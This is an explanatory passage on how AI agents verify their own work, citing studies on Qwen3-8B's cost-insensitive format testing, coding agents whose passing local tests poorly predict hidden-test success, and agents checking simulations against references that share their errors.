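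Ding and colleagues found a similar insensitivity to cost when Qwen3-8B had to read data files in unknown formats. It could test a file's format first or run its code straight away. The better choice depended on the relative costs, but the model always tested first, even after reinforcement learning on the task. It began to adapt when the researchers gave it estimates of how likely each format was, though adding these estimates to the training raised the average reward by only 3.5%.

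*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA) (2026)* reports that coding agents ran tests in 99.7% of the cases it sampled. Yet in a wider count covering ten models, 59% of the agents' failures came after their tests had passed locally.

A check is of little use if it would probably give the same result whether or not the work was sound. In *FeatureArc (2026)*, agents added features to a program in stages, and researchers judged each stage by tests hidden from the agents. Of all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, compared with 52.7% of stages where the agent's own final test had passed. An agent that knew these rates should therefore become only about two percentage points more confident when its own test passes. When the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, only 24.5% of stages that passed the agent's own final test also passed the hidden ones.

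Dr Rao's second test was useful only because its errors were independent of the first test's. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models (2026)* examined failed attempts to write engineering simulations and found that agents' checks often lacked this independence. In 71 cases (28.5%), the agent had checked its program against reference calculations that shared the program's error or unvalidated assumption. In another 15 cases, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version without checking it.
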